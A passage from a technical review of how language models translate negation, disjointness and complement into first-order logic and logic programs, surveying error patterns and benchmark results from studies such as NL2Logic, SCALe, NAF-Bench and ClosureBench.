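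Brunello and colleagues found in their survey that many datasets of single sentences have no background axioms or leave them implicit, and that only a small part of the research deals with them. A few systems have the model choose from a set of candidate axioms before it translates. FOLIO's auditors took a more direct approach and stored the missing formula alongside any conclusion that follows only with unstated knowledge.

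The Web Ontology Language (OWL) has dedicated statements for disjoint classes and complements, including one that declares all the classes in a list mutually disjoint. This report does not cover translation into OWL or other ontology languages, so the results above are not evidence about how well models do it.

### "Unhappy" and "not happy"

Most word pairs that look like complements, such as "happy" and "unhappy", are only disjoint. Nobody is both happy and unhappy about the same thing at the same time, but many people are neither.

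An ontology can treat "unhappy" in several ways, and the solver's answers depend on which one it uses:

| Treatment of "unhappy" | Ann is unhappy. Is she happy? | Ben is not happy. Is he unhappy? | Ben is not unhappy. Is he happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Happy(x) | no | yes | yes |
| Unhappy(x), with no axiom | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Unhappy(x), disjoint from Happy(x) | no | unknown | unknown |
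| Unhappy(x), the complement of Happy(x) | no | yes | yes |

The disjointness row fits ordinary English best. If a model translates "unhappy" as ¬Happy(x), it makes "happy" and "unhappy" complements without stating an axiom. "Ben is not unhappy" then becomes ¬¬Happy(ben), which is equivalent to Happy(ben), although the English sentence usually makes a weaker claim.

The opposite mistake is to translate "not happy" as Unhappy(x). An equivalence test with no axioms correctly scores this translation 0, because someone who is not happy may not be unhappy either. But the test would also score Odd(seven) 0 as a translation of "Seven is not even", even if the domain contained only integers. It would need the complement axiom to count Odd(seven) as equivalent to ¬Even(seven).

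A definition worded with "if" can also express complement. "A number is odd if it is not even" literally means ∀x(¬Even(x) → Odd(x)), so every number is even or odd, possibly both. In a definition, though, "if" means "exactly when", and replacing → with ↔ gives complement. In the earlier domain of two objects, a formula of the → form is true in 9 of the 16 situations, and one of the ↔ form is true in 4.

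The third relevant type of ambiguity in the audit is whether an "if" sentence is a definition. The example says that an organization is non-profit if it meets three conditions, one of which is that it does not distribute profits to its owners. Brunello and colleagues use → unless the context makes it clear that the sentence is a definition, so a model that treats such a sentence as a definition can score 0 for a sensible reading.

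### "All", "no", "some" and "some not"

Traditional logic uses four types of statement: "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" and "Some S are not P". Only "No S are P" states that S and P are disjoint, and *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) translates it as ∀x(S(x) → ¬P(x)) or the equivalent ¬∃x(S(x) ∧ P(x)).

Zong and Lin (2024), in *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited*, tested whether GPT-4 could rewrite ordinary English statements as one of these four types. GPT-4 wrote standardised English sentences rather than formulas, but each type has a standard formula, so the task is close to the first half of a translation into logic. GPT-4 correctly rewrote 87.3% of 371 statements from logic textbooks. The model is now old, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

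Some phrasings in the textbook statements make disjointness and complement easy to confuse. "All except employees are eligible" usually means that everyone else is eligible and no employee is, so the two classes are complements: ∀x(Eligible(x) ↔ ¬Employee(x)). "None but employees are eligible" means that only employees are eligible: ∀x(Eligible(x) → Employee(x)). Despite the word "none", this sentence does not make the classes disjoint.

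Statements already in standard form seem to be easier. Zong and Lin also gave GPT-4 a set of 116 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, although 57 of these syllogisms leave a premise unstated. GPT-4 identified the types of all three statements in 87.9% of the syllogisms. If its errors were independent, it classified about 96% of the individual statements correctly. Zong and Lin attribute this result to most of the statements already being in standard form.

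GPT-4 did worse on SylloFigure, a dataset of syllogisms based on sentences that people wrote:

| GPT-4's label | Result |
|---|---|
| "All" | 33.2% of the 1,546 statements with this label should have been "some" |
| "Some" | much more accurate, but sometimes confused with "some not" |

Confusing "some" with "some not" adds or removes a negation. The larger error, "all" for "some", changes the quantifier and has a partly technical cause. Logicians usually treat a statement about one individual, such as "Socrates is mortal", as an "all" statement. Zong and Lin used language models to label the SylloFigure statements. Nearly 65% were labelled as being of this kind, though the models sometimes put other statements in this group by mistake. The convention is unnecessary in first-order logic, where "Socrates is mortal" translates to Mortal(socrates).

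Also, the percentages measure how often a label was correct once GPT-4 had assigned it, not how many statements of each type GPT-4 got right. The dataset offers very little evidence about disjointness. GPT-4 assigned a valid form to 617 of the 868 SylloFigure syllogisms that Zong and Lin examined, and only one of these forms contains a "no" statement.

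## Error patterns found by reading wrong translations

A low score does not show what is wrong with a formula, so some researchers have read mistranslations and described the patterns they found. The table gives an example of each pattern that involves a negation or a quantifier. The last column describes a situation in which the wrong formula is true but the sentence is false.

| Pattern | Sentence | Right formula | Wrong formula | Situation that separates them |
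|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped and added negation | Either Rina is a student and unaware that caffeine is a drug, or she is a non-student who knows it | (Student(rina) ∧ ¬Aware(rina)) ∨ (¬Student(rina) ∧ Aware(rina)) | (Student(rina) ∧ Aware(rina)) ∨ (¬Student(rina) ∧ ¬Aware(rina)) | Rina is a student and knows that caffeine is a drug |
| Wrong scope | Alice is not a student and does not like coffee | ¬Student(alice) ∧ ¬Like(alice, coffee) | ¬(Student(alice) ∧ ¬Like(alice, coffee)) | Alice is a student who likes coffee |
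| Negation inside a word | Ann failed the exam | Took(ann, exam) ∧ ¬Passed(ann, exam) | ¬Passed(ann, exam) | Ann never took the exam |
| Swapped quantifier | All rabbits have fur | ∀x(Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)) | ∃x(Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)) | There is a bald rabbit and a stone |
| ∃ with → instead of ∧ | Some musicians love music | ∃x(Musician(x) ∧ Love(x, music)) | ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) | There are no musicians |
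| Reversed conditional | A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities | ∀x(Vacation(x) ∧ Scenery(x) ∧ Activities(x) → Relaxing(x)) | ∀x(Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → Scenery(x) ∧ Activities(x)) | A vacation includes both but is stressful |
| Compound predicate that hides a "not" | No athlete never exercises | ∀x(Athlete(x) → ∃t Exercises(x, t)) | ∀x(Athlete(x) → ¬NeverExercises(x)) | An athlete exercises at no time, but NeverExercises is false of everyone |

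The exam sentence is invented, and the others come from published work. People wrote the wrong formula about musicians for FOLIO, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one about vacations for MALLS.

### How NL2Logic builds a formula

Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, describe a system in which a model builds each formula as a tree, one operator at a time:

1. The model classifies the sentence as atomic, quantified, negated or compound (with "and", "or" or "if").
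2. If the sentence is not atomic, the model picks out only the outermost operator and rewrites the rest as one or two complete sentences. For example, it splits "Alice sings and dances" into "and", "Alice sings" and "Alice dances".
3. Each new sentence goes back to step 1, until only atomic sentences remain.
4. An ordinary program turns the finished tree into code for a solver.

The program in step 4 places the brackets and declares the symbols, so nearly all the formulas are well formed. Their meaning still depends on the model's choices in the first three steps.

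Words such as "unable", "unaware" and "inconsistent" often confuse the model in step 2. It may decide that the outermost operator of "John is unable to walk" is "not". The rest should then be "John is able to walk", which is atomic and would end the process. Instead, the model sometimes produces this:

- "John is unable to walk" becomes "not" and "John is not unable to walk"
- "John is not unable to walk" becomes "not" and "John is unable to walk"

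The second line leads back to the original sentence, so the process never ends. Each step preserves the meaning, because a statement is equivalent to the negation of its negation, but the sentence never gets simpler. The prompt tells the model to look only for literal negations such as "not" and "no", but the instruction evidently doesn't always work.

The sentence about Alice contains two negations joined by "and", so "and" should be the outermost operator. The model occasionally chooses "not" instead. Its instructions are to remove only the outermost negation, which would leave "Alice is a student and does not like coffee" and lead to the wrong formula in the table. That formula is equivalent to "If Alice is a student, she likes coffee". ∀uto∃val's ambiguous description of ¬p10 ∧ (¬p9 ∨ p7) led to the same kind of scope error.

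Putra and colleagues' prompt for quantified sentences could lead a model to mistranslate "no". It lists "no one" with "all" and "every" as a sign of ∀, and asks the model to rewrite the sentence without the quantifier. A model that followed this literally would translate "No one sleeps" as ∀x Sleep(x), "Everyone sleeps", instead of ∀x ¬Sleep(x). The prompt for negated sentences avoids the problem by splitting "Nobody loves me" into "not" and "Somebody loves me". Putra and colleagues don't report any output with this error.

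The formula about Rina comes from the paper's illustration of a successful parse, a tree meant to show how the system handles nested negations. The formula printed below the tree swaps "aware" and "unaware", with one ¬ missing and another superfluous. The correct formula is equivalent to Student(rina) ⊕ Aware(rina) and the printed one to Student(rina) ↔ Aware(rina), so they disagree in all four combinations of truth values. The mistake may be a typing error rather than the model's output, but a solver would have accepted the formula without reporting an error either way.

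Well-formed translations often led to wrong labels. With the model Gemma 2 27B, 99% of NL2Logic's translations from FOLIO were well formed, but only 40% of the labels were right, and guessing among the three labels would get 33%. Another method, which restricts the model's output to a formal grammar, produced valid syntax only 81% of the time with the same model but got 61% of the labels right. Putra and colleagues suggest that splitting sentences can do harm when they don't divide naturally. Their system also translates each sentence separately, so "father" in one sentence and "parent" in another become unrelated predicates.

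### Negations inside words

A translator can avoid NL2Logic's loop by treating "unable" as an ordinary predicate, Unable(x). Brunello and colleagues did something similar when they audited FOLIO, keeping both InActive and Disinterested as positive predicates in a story about a school club. This is safer than replacing "disinterested" with ¬Interested, because a disinterested judge is impartial and may still find the case interesting. Unable and Able, like InActive and Active, would then need an extra axiom to connect them.

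Verbs can contain negations too. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues offer a third translation of "Every student passed some exam", which says that every student has a sufficient grade in some exam:

∀x(Student(x) → ∃y∃g(Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

"Ann failed the exam" means that she has a grade and the grade is not sufficient. If the only available predicate is Passed, a translator may write ¬Passed(ann, exam), which is also true if Ann was ill and missed the exam. The ¬ is in the right place, but the vocabulary has no predicate for taking the exam.

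### The error classes of 2024

An earlier attempt at a full list of errors comes from Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*. They studied LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, which are now old, and divided the errors they found into 12 types. Seven are errors of syntax, such as a missing quantifier or bracket. The other five affect the meaning or the consistent use of symbols:

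- a predicate that is missing, misused or combined with another
- the wrong quantifier
- two predicates for the same idea
- a predicate with a different number of arguments in different formulas
- a word used both as a predicate and as the name of an individual, as in Platypus(platypus)

There is no separate error type for negation, but several of the examples contain a negation. One wrong formula is ∃x(FleaBeetle(x) → ¬InFamily(x, chrysomelidae)), where the quantifier should be ∀. The negation is correct, but anything that is not a flea beetle makes the formula true, so a solver can't use it to conclude that a particular flea beetle is outside the family.

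In another example, a model translated one statement about height as ¬High(newHaven) and another as Low(towerA), and Thatikonda and colleagues corrected the second to ¬High(towerA). This lets the solver connect the two statements. But the correction treats "low" as the complement of "high", when the two are only disjoint, like "happy" and "unhappy". Keeping Low and adding a disjointness axiom would preserve the difference.

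Their counts cover only two broad groups: errors that stop the solver from running, and wrong answers from formulas that run. The table shows the results for the 203 conclusions in FOLIO's validation set.

| Model | Syntax errors | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 19 | 113 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 35 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B after training on about 10,000 examples | 48 | 99 | 56 |

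Training halved Mistral's syntax errors but nearly tripled its wrong answers. A formula that doesn't parse cannot give a wrong answer, so fixing the syntax probably exposed existing errors in meaning. The "wrong answers" column depends on FOLIO's labels, so it is not a count of mistranslations.

### "No members of Pappy's"

Yang and colleagues (2023) show how their model, LogicLLaMA, corrected a translation by GPT-3.5. The source sentence begins "No members of Pappy's have starred for a show" and concerns shows that piloted on BBC Two or BBC Three. Pappy's is a British comedy group. The table shortens the names in the published formulas and makes them more uniform.

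| Origin | Formula |
|---|---|
| FOLIO's reference | ∀x∀y(Member(x) ∧ Starred(x, y) → ¬(OnTwo(x) ∨ OnThree(x))) |
| GPT-3.5 | ∀x(Member(x) → ¬∃y(Show(y) ∧ Starred(x, y) ∧ (OnTwo(y) ∨ OnThree(y)))) |
| LogicLLaMA, correcting in one go | ¬∃x(Member(x) ∧ StarredOnTwo(x) ∨ StarredOnThree(x)) |
| LogicLLaMA, correcting in steps | ∀x∀y(Member(x) ∧ Starred(x, y) → ¬(Show(y) ∧ (OnTwo(y) ∨ OnThree(y)))) |

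GPT-3.5's formula was already right, and the reference is wrong. Because x stands for the member and y for the show, the reference means that the member did not pilot on either channel. If a member starred in a BBC Two pilot, the sentence is false but the reference can still be true.

The one-go correction made the translation worse. By the usual convention ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, so without further brackets the formula means that no member has starred in a BBC Two pilot and that nobody at all has starred in a BBC Three pilot. An actor from outside the group who did so would make the formula false but not the sentence. The formula needs brackets around the two options:

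¬∃x(Member(x) ∧ (StarredOnTwo(x) ∨ StarredOnThree(x)))

In its stepwise correction, LogicLLaMA replaced the ∃y after the ¬ with a ∀y at the front, which gives an equivalent formula. The result looks more like the reference, and the training rewarded that similarity.

### Compound predicates

The predicate StarredOnThree combines a person, a show and a channel. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often combined information this way when it wrote formulas for MALLS. For a fruit whose color "has changed from green to red", it wrote ColorChangedToRed(x). They wanted separate predicates for the color before and after, and they added a reminder to the prompt whenever predicate names became too long. The later audit of MALLS still found some long names.

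Compound predicates do the most harm when their names contain part of the logic. NeverExercises contains both a negation and a quantifier over times. Suppose the text also says that Bo is an athlete, and the question is whether Bo ever exercises. The answer should be "yes", but the solver cannot derive ∃t Exercises(bo, t) from ¬NeverExercises(bo) because it does not parse the "never" inside the name. In Thatikonda and colleagues' list, the formula with NeverExercises appears under a different heading, apparently because the model had added a note after it, "Never: does not exist a time", which contains the logic missing from the formula.

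The answers could still be right if every sentence in a text used NeverExercises in the same way. Errors arise when another sentence mentions exercise in different words.

### One concept, two predicates

Writers often vary their words, and a model may then give one concept several predicates. Suppose a text contains these three statements, which contradict each other if "pupil" and "student" mean the same thing:

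- "No student has a key": ∀x(Student(x) → ¬HasKey(x))
- "Ann is a pupil": Pupil(ann)
- "Ann has a key": HasKey(ann)

If the second formula were Student(ann), the solver would derive ¬HasKey(ann) and find the contradiction. With Pupil(ann), all three formulas can be true together, for example if Ann is a pupil with a key and nobody is a student, so the solver reports that the text is consistent. No negation is missing or misplaced, but the "no" in the first sentence does not apply to Ann. Adding the axiom ∀x(Pupil(x) → Student(x)) would restore the contradiction.

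Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They reworded five existing sets of reasoning problems so that repeated concepts appeared in different words, and called the result SCALe (later SoLT). Their program finds repeated expressions in each problem, looks up alternatives in synonym and paraphrase dictionaries, and uses a language model to change the sentence structure. It then discards any sentence whose meaning seems to have shifted too far.

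The table shows the share of problems the solver answered correctly, averaged over the five sets, one of which was run with two solvers.

| Model | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with a table of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 49% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 37% | 56% |

The study's text gives an overall drop from 51% to 24%, while its results table gives higher figures, but the drop is large in both. People had little trouble with the new wording, answering between 94% and 98% of 200 questions correctly in each version.

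Li and colleagues also counted how many different predicates a model used for each concept, checking the counts by hand. GPT-4 averaged 0.02 extra predicates per concept with the original wording and 0.41 with varied wording. In a smaller test with hand-made changes, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when pronouns or indirect descriptions replaced a name, and by 22 points with synonyms. Changing a word's part of speech lowered it by 13 points, and changing the sentence structure by 11.

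Telling the models to use the same symbol for the same concept, with examples, made no significant difference. Having the model keep a table of expressions and their symbols as it translated did help. When a new expression overlaps with an old one, the model splits it into parts. For example, if "show" is already in the table, PopularShow(x) becomes Popular(x) ∧ Show(x), and the model revises its earlier formulas to match. This also removes some compound predicates.

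Li and colleagues then read the errors in two of the settings. The table of symbols had corrected about half of them by making the symbols consistent. Most of the remaining errors had other causes, such as mistranslated logical relations. Mistranslated relations would include misplaced negations, but Li and colleagues didn't count those separately.

### Counted errors and newer models

None of these studies gives a rate for any of the seven patterns in the first table, so their examples show that models can make these errors but not how often they do. Putra and colleagues call the "unable" loop and the wrong operator order common, but they count only syntax errors. Across 13 models and 7,100 sentences, syntax errors affected slightly under 5% of translations, with rates from 0.4% for Gemma 2 27B to 25% for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

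The audit of MALLS comes closer to measuring a model's error rate, because GPT-4 wrote the formulas. Of the 100 formulas audited, 39 were well formed but had the wrong meaning. That is a high rate for a leading model of 2023, though GPT-4 was also inventing the sentences and predicates.

Newer models do much better when they are given the symbols. Brunello and colleagues conclude in their survey that leading reasoning models get strong results on this task with a simple prompt to think step by step. In the audit, Gemma 4 31B matched the corrected reference for 46 of the 49 unambiguous MALLS sentences, so if those references are right, at most three of its translations contain any of the errors in the first table.

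A supplied list of symbols also prevents most cases of one concept getting two predicates, since the list normally has only one for each concept. Models that choose their own predicates still make this error, and stronger reasoning does not seem to eliminate it. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, in a system that revises its formulas several times. On the reworded problems, it still used between 0.33 and 0.52 extra symbols per concept, or roughly seven to ten extra predicates for a text with 20 concepts.

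## Following a stated meaning of "not"

A supplied list of symbols specifies which predicates a formula may use but leaves the meaning of "not" open. Z3 and other first-order solvers use classical negation, while Prolog and many other logic programming languages use default negation, where "not p" is true if the program cannot prove p. A translation that is correct for one kind of solver can therefore be wrong for the other.

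Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski, in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, illustrate the difference with two rules about people charged with a crime:

- charged(x) ∧ ¬guilty(x) → acquitted(x)
- charged(x) ∧ not guilty(x) → acquitted(x)

The first rule acquits people who are proven not guilty, and the second acquits anyone who is not proven guilty. The sentence "Anyone who is charged but not guilty is acquitted" could mean either.

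Default negation is a poor way to express that two classes are complements. If a translator writes "Guilty is the opposite of innocent" as not innocent(x) → guilty(x), anyone who cannot be proved innocent is classified as guilty. Similarly, a rule that lets drivers cross a railway if "not train" holds would let them cross without checking for a train.

Some formal languages have two negations. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, uses "not" for default negation and "-" for what *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) calls classical or strong negation. The name "classical" is misleading, because qualified(tom) and -qualified(tom) cannot both be true, but it is possible that neither holds. They are disjoint, like "happy" and "unhappy", and become complements only if the programmer adds a rule that one of them must hold. Alferes and colleagues give the example of an employer who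 hires qualified candidates, rejects unqualified ones and interviews the rest, a group that would be empty if "unqualified" were written with ¬.

### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that cannot be proved is considered false. For example, if a timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., people usually conclude that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that is neither proved nor refuted is considered unknown. First-order solvers work this way.

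The following sentences come from an example in *ProofWriter*, a 2020 paper by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark:

- Erin is young.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.

Nothing in the text makes Erin blue, so a program cannot prove that she is kind. Under the closed-world assumption, she is therefore not kind, which makes her big. Under the open-world assumption, she might be kind, so whether she is big is unknown.

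| Target language | Translation of the second sentence | Is Erin big? |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog | big(X) :- young(X), \\+ kind(X). | yes |
| First-order logic | ∀x(Young(x) ∧ ¬Kind(x) → Big(x)) | unknown |

In Prolog, ":-" means "if" and "\\+" is default negation. Both translations are faithful to the sentence. To get the closed-world answer from a first-order solver, a translator would have to add that nobody is blue and that only blue people are kind, which the text doesn't state.

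Tafjord and colleagues made their ProofWriter dataset in a closed-world version, where the answers are True and False, and an open-world version, which adds Unknown. Even the open-world version differs from first-order logic, because its rules work only forwards, from conditions to conclusions. Suppose all young animals are green and the eagle is not green. A first-order solver can conclude that the eagle is not young, since otherwise it would be green. ProofWriter's rules do not allow this step, so its answer is Unknown.

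*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) lists six ProofWriter questions that are labeled Unknown but can be answered with a proof by contradiction. It treats the labels as mistakes, but they seem to follow from the dataset's definition of truth. A model that translated these six texts correctly into first-order logic would still have its answers marked wrong.

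Models do not always follow an assumption stated in the prompt. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models short sets of facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In one example, a service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the facts don't mention approval. The prompt specifies a closed world, an open world or a mixture in which only certain predicates have complete records.

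Each of the 320 scenarios appears once with each of the three assumptions. The models got between 71% and 99.9% of all answers right, but many scenarios have the same answer under every assumption. A program that always treated missing facts as unknown would get 70% right. In the 192 scenarios where the assumption changes the answer, the share with all three answers right ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 94% of all answers right, but it got all three right in only 77% of these 192 scenarios.

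Models had the most trouble with the mixed assumption. Several often answered "unknown" even though the prompt listed the relevant predicate as complete. Maverick's near-perfect score suggests the instructions were clear enough. The models wrote no formulas, so these are errors in reasoning about missing facts rather than in translation.

### One program, four answers

Default negation itself has several readings, which can disagree when statements deny one another in a loop. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a test called NAF-Bench ("NAF" stands for "negation as failure") to find out whether models can follow the reading they are told to use. One of its examples is this program, with the question of whether a is true:

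- a :- b. (a is true if b is true)
- b :- not c. (b is true if c is not true)
- c :- not d.
- d :- not b.

Prolog's proof procedure, SLDNF, tries to prove a by proving b. It can prove b only if its attempt to prove c fails. But c depends on d, which depends on b again, so the search never ends.

The well-founded reading has a third truth value, "undefined", for statements that depend on such a loop and have no other support. Here a, b, c and d are all undefined.

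The other two readings use stable models. A stable model is a set containing exactly the statements that the rules can prove if everything outside the set counts as "not true". This program has no stable model, because both options for b lead to a contradiction. If b is in the set, the rule for d does not apply, so c is provable, which blocks the rule for b, and b cannot be proved. If b is not in the set, d is provable, so c is not, and b is therefore provable.

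| Reading | Condition for "yes" | Is a true? |
|---|---|---|
| SLDNF | the search finds a proof | the search never ends |
| Well-founded | a has support outside any unresolved loop | undefined |
| Credulous | a is in at least one stable model | no |
| Skeptical | a is in every stable model | yes |

The skeptical "yes" is vacuous, just as "Every bird is a mammal" is true in a domain without birds.

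In classical logic, the result depends on which connective the translator uses. If the translator writes the rules as implications, such as ¬c → b, a first-order solver cannot determine whether a is true, because all four statements could be true, or only c and d. If the translator uses ↔ instead, the formulas b ↔ ¬c, c ↔ ¬d and d ↔ ¬b contradict one another, so every conclusion follows.

The rules e :- not f and f :- not e, by contrast, form a loop with an even number of negations. They have two stable models, one containing only e and the other only f. The credulous answer to "Is e true?" is therefore yes, and the skeptical answer is no. If another statement follows from e and also from f, it is in both stable models, so both answers about it are yes.

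### How well models follow the reading they are given

The main test has 120 programs, 30 of each type in the table below. Each program appears in five prompts, one for each of the four readings and one that names no reading, for a total of 600. A generator produced the programs and translated them into English rule by rule. Bao and colleagues found the correct answers using clingo for stable models, SWI-Prolog for SLDNF and a third solver for the well-founded reading.

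| Type of program | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Even loop, question depends on one side | yes | no | undefined | never ends |
| Odd loop | no | yes | undefined | never ends |
| Even loop, either side is enough | yes | yes | undefined | never ends |

The models chose among "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined". The last option is correct for both "undefined" and "never ends".

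The next table shows their accuracy with each reading. The last column comes from a separate test with 160 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set differed only in the order of the rules, which does not affect the correct answer. The column shows how often a model gave different answers within a set.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF | Changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
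| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% | 67% |
| Llama3-8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% | 64% |

The bottom three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. For each reading, three of the four types of program have the same correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score 75%. None of the three reached 75% with any reading.

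o4-mini usually recognised that the statements in a loop were undefined but then treated a statement that depended on them as false. If all its errors with the well-founded reading were on the 90 programs with an undefined answer, it got about 74% of those right.

Qwen2.5-coder correctly chose "cannot be determined" for 91% of the undefined answers. But it scored 74% overall with this reading, which implies that it got fewer than half of the loop-free programs right, so it probably chose that option too often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 31%, partly because of the answer format. Its written reasoning reached "undefined" in about 80% of the undefined cases, but it selected the matching option only about a quarter of the time.

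Some correct answers came from faulty reasoning. For the odd loops, the skeptical answer is "yes" because there are no stable models, but a language model that ignores the loop and follows the rules also answers "yes". Llama3-8B got 25 of these 30 questions right and never mentioned that there were no stable models. When the prompt asked for the credulous reading of the same programs, it got two right. Qwen2.5-coder's correct answers fell from 23 to three.

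Larger programs were not consistently harder for the open-weight models. However, their answers changed in 23% to 41% of cases when the same logic was worded in terms of alarms, audits or escalating a problem.

These three models are a weak basis for judging current open-weight models. Bao and colleagues also published a harder set of 77 programs, on which Gemma 4 31B scored between 78% and 100%, depending on the reading. The main limitation of the frontier models' results is that the 120 programs are all about the same size. The models' perfect scores do not show that they could handle larger programs or several interacting loops.

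The programs are also artificial. A typical rule reads "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", which leaves little doubt about where the "not" belongs. The four readings differ only when a program contains a loop of this kind, and the test does not measure how often such loops occur in real laws or medical guidelines. It scores answers rather than formulas, so a perfect result shows that a model can reason with a stated meaning of "not", without showing that it would translate a natural sentence correctly.

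### When the prompt names no reading

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers as each other on all 120 programs when the prompt didn't specify a reading of "not". They answered "yes" if there was no loop or if either side of an even loop was enough, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. They gave a definite answer only if the loop had at least one consistent resolution and every such resolution led to that answer.

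This policy is sensible but matches none of the four readings. It agrees with the well-founded reading and SLDNF on 90 of the 120 programs, and with each of the stable-model readings on 60. It is closer to how a first-order solver would treat the rules if they used ↔, except that an odd loop would then be a contradiction. A user who wants one of the four readings therefore has to name it, even with these two models.

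o4-mini followed a similar pattern for the loops but answered "cannot be determined" for 18 of the 30 loop-free programs. The open-weight models had no consistent default.

### Translating first

Bao and colleagues also had the open-weight models translate 44 programs from English back into rules, and a solver then applied the well-founded reading to those rules. In the table, unusable output counts as wrong.

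| Model | Answered directly | Translated first | Unusable translations | Usable, but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 95% | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45% | 77% | 6 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 48% | 70% | 2 | 11 |

All three models did much better when they only had to translate. The last column gives a lower bound on the number of usable translations that changed the meaning, because a faulty program can still lead to the right answer.

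However, the models did not have to decide how to express the negation, which is one of the main difficulties, because the translation prompt gave them the rule for writing "X holds if and only if Y does not" as `x :- not y`. In first-order logic, the same sentence means that X and Y are complements, X ↔ ¬Y, so Y can also be derived from the falsity of X. The prompt's one-way rule is right for these programs because the English sentences were generated from such rules.

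Two other methods helped. Asking the models to state the truth value of every statement before answering raised Qwen2.5-coder's score from 59% to 82% and DeepSeek-R1's from 45% to 57%, but left Llama3-8B's at 48%. Training two small models on worked solutions raised their scores from 41% and 59% to over 90%. The second gain depended on the wording of the problems. One model trained on stories got 28 of 44 abstract versions of the same problems right, compared with 30 before training.

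*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on PARARULE-Plus, a dataset in which "not" has a more unusual meaning. In a rule, "not" means that the text does not directly state the fact, even if other rules imply it. In a question, it means that the fact cannot be derived at all.

One text implies that Charlie is dull but does not state it. It also contains the rules "If someone is not dull then they are kind" and "If someone is kind then they are smart". By the dataset's definition, Charlie counts as "not dull" in the first rule, so he is kind and therefore smart. The prompt explained this definition, but o4-mini, reasoning in English, derived that Charlie was dull and wrongly concluded that he was not smart.

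Mensfelt and colleagues collected 200 cases in which ordinary default negation would give a different answer or never finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95% right when it reasoned in English and 100% when it translated into Prolog. o4-mini got 94% by reasoning, and GPT-4.1 got 99% by translating. But the correct answer is "false" in all 200 cases. Prolog also returns "false" if a mistake in the program prevents it from proving a positive statement, so some faulty translations could have scored as correct.

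In a more varied sample of 400 cases, both models' translations always led to the right answer. Ordinary default negation would have given a different answer or run forever in only 21 of these cases. The prompt again specified how to translate each "not". For "if someone is not high then they are dull", it gave the right rule, which checks only the stated facts, alongside the wrong one, which uses \\+ high(X).

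Without such instructions, a model has to choose which kind of negation to use. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes an agent that translated the European Union's data protection law into rules and sometimes confused the two kinds. One rule is meant to establish that no exception applies, such as the exception for data needed to protect someone's vital interests. The agent made "no vital interests basis" a fact that someone has to establish. In legal reasoning, the normal assumption is that there is no such basis until someone shows that there is, so the translation shifts the burden of proof. The outcome was still correct because the case description explicitly stated all of these negative facts. If it had left one out, the rule would not have applied.

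## Negation tests that involve no formula

Much of the research on negation in language models involves no formulas. Researchers check whether a model takes account of the "not" when it answers questions or chooses between English sentences. Some of these tests cover newer models than most translation studies do. But a model may be good at answering questions that contain "not" and bad at putting ¬ in the right place, or the reverse.

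### Choosing the negation of a sentence

*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests whether models can pick out the negation of a sentence from four rewritten versions of it. The test has 1,261 items, nearly all based on long sentences from Wikipedia. One sentence says that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome (L), spans over 242 million base pairs (S) and makes up almost 8% of the DNA in a cell (D). The table shortens the four options and adds a formula for each, treating every clause as a claim about chromosome 2.

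| Option | Rewritten sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | It isn't the second-largest, and it spans over 242 million pairs and makes up almost 8% | ¬L ∧ S ∧ D |
| Local negation | It is the second-largest, but doesn't span over 242 million pairs or make up almost 8% | L ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬D |
| Contradiction | It is the smallest, spans under 50 million pairs and makes up less than 2% | implies ¬L ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬D |
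| Paraphrase | It is the second-biggest, with over 242 million pairs and nearly 8% | L ∧ S ∧ D |

The local negation has the wrong scope, because the "not" applies only to the subordinate clauses. The option labelled a contradiction is what logicians call a contrary, because both that option and the original sentence would be false if chromosome 2 were the fifth-largest.

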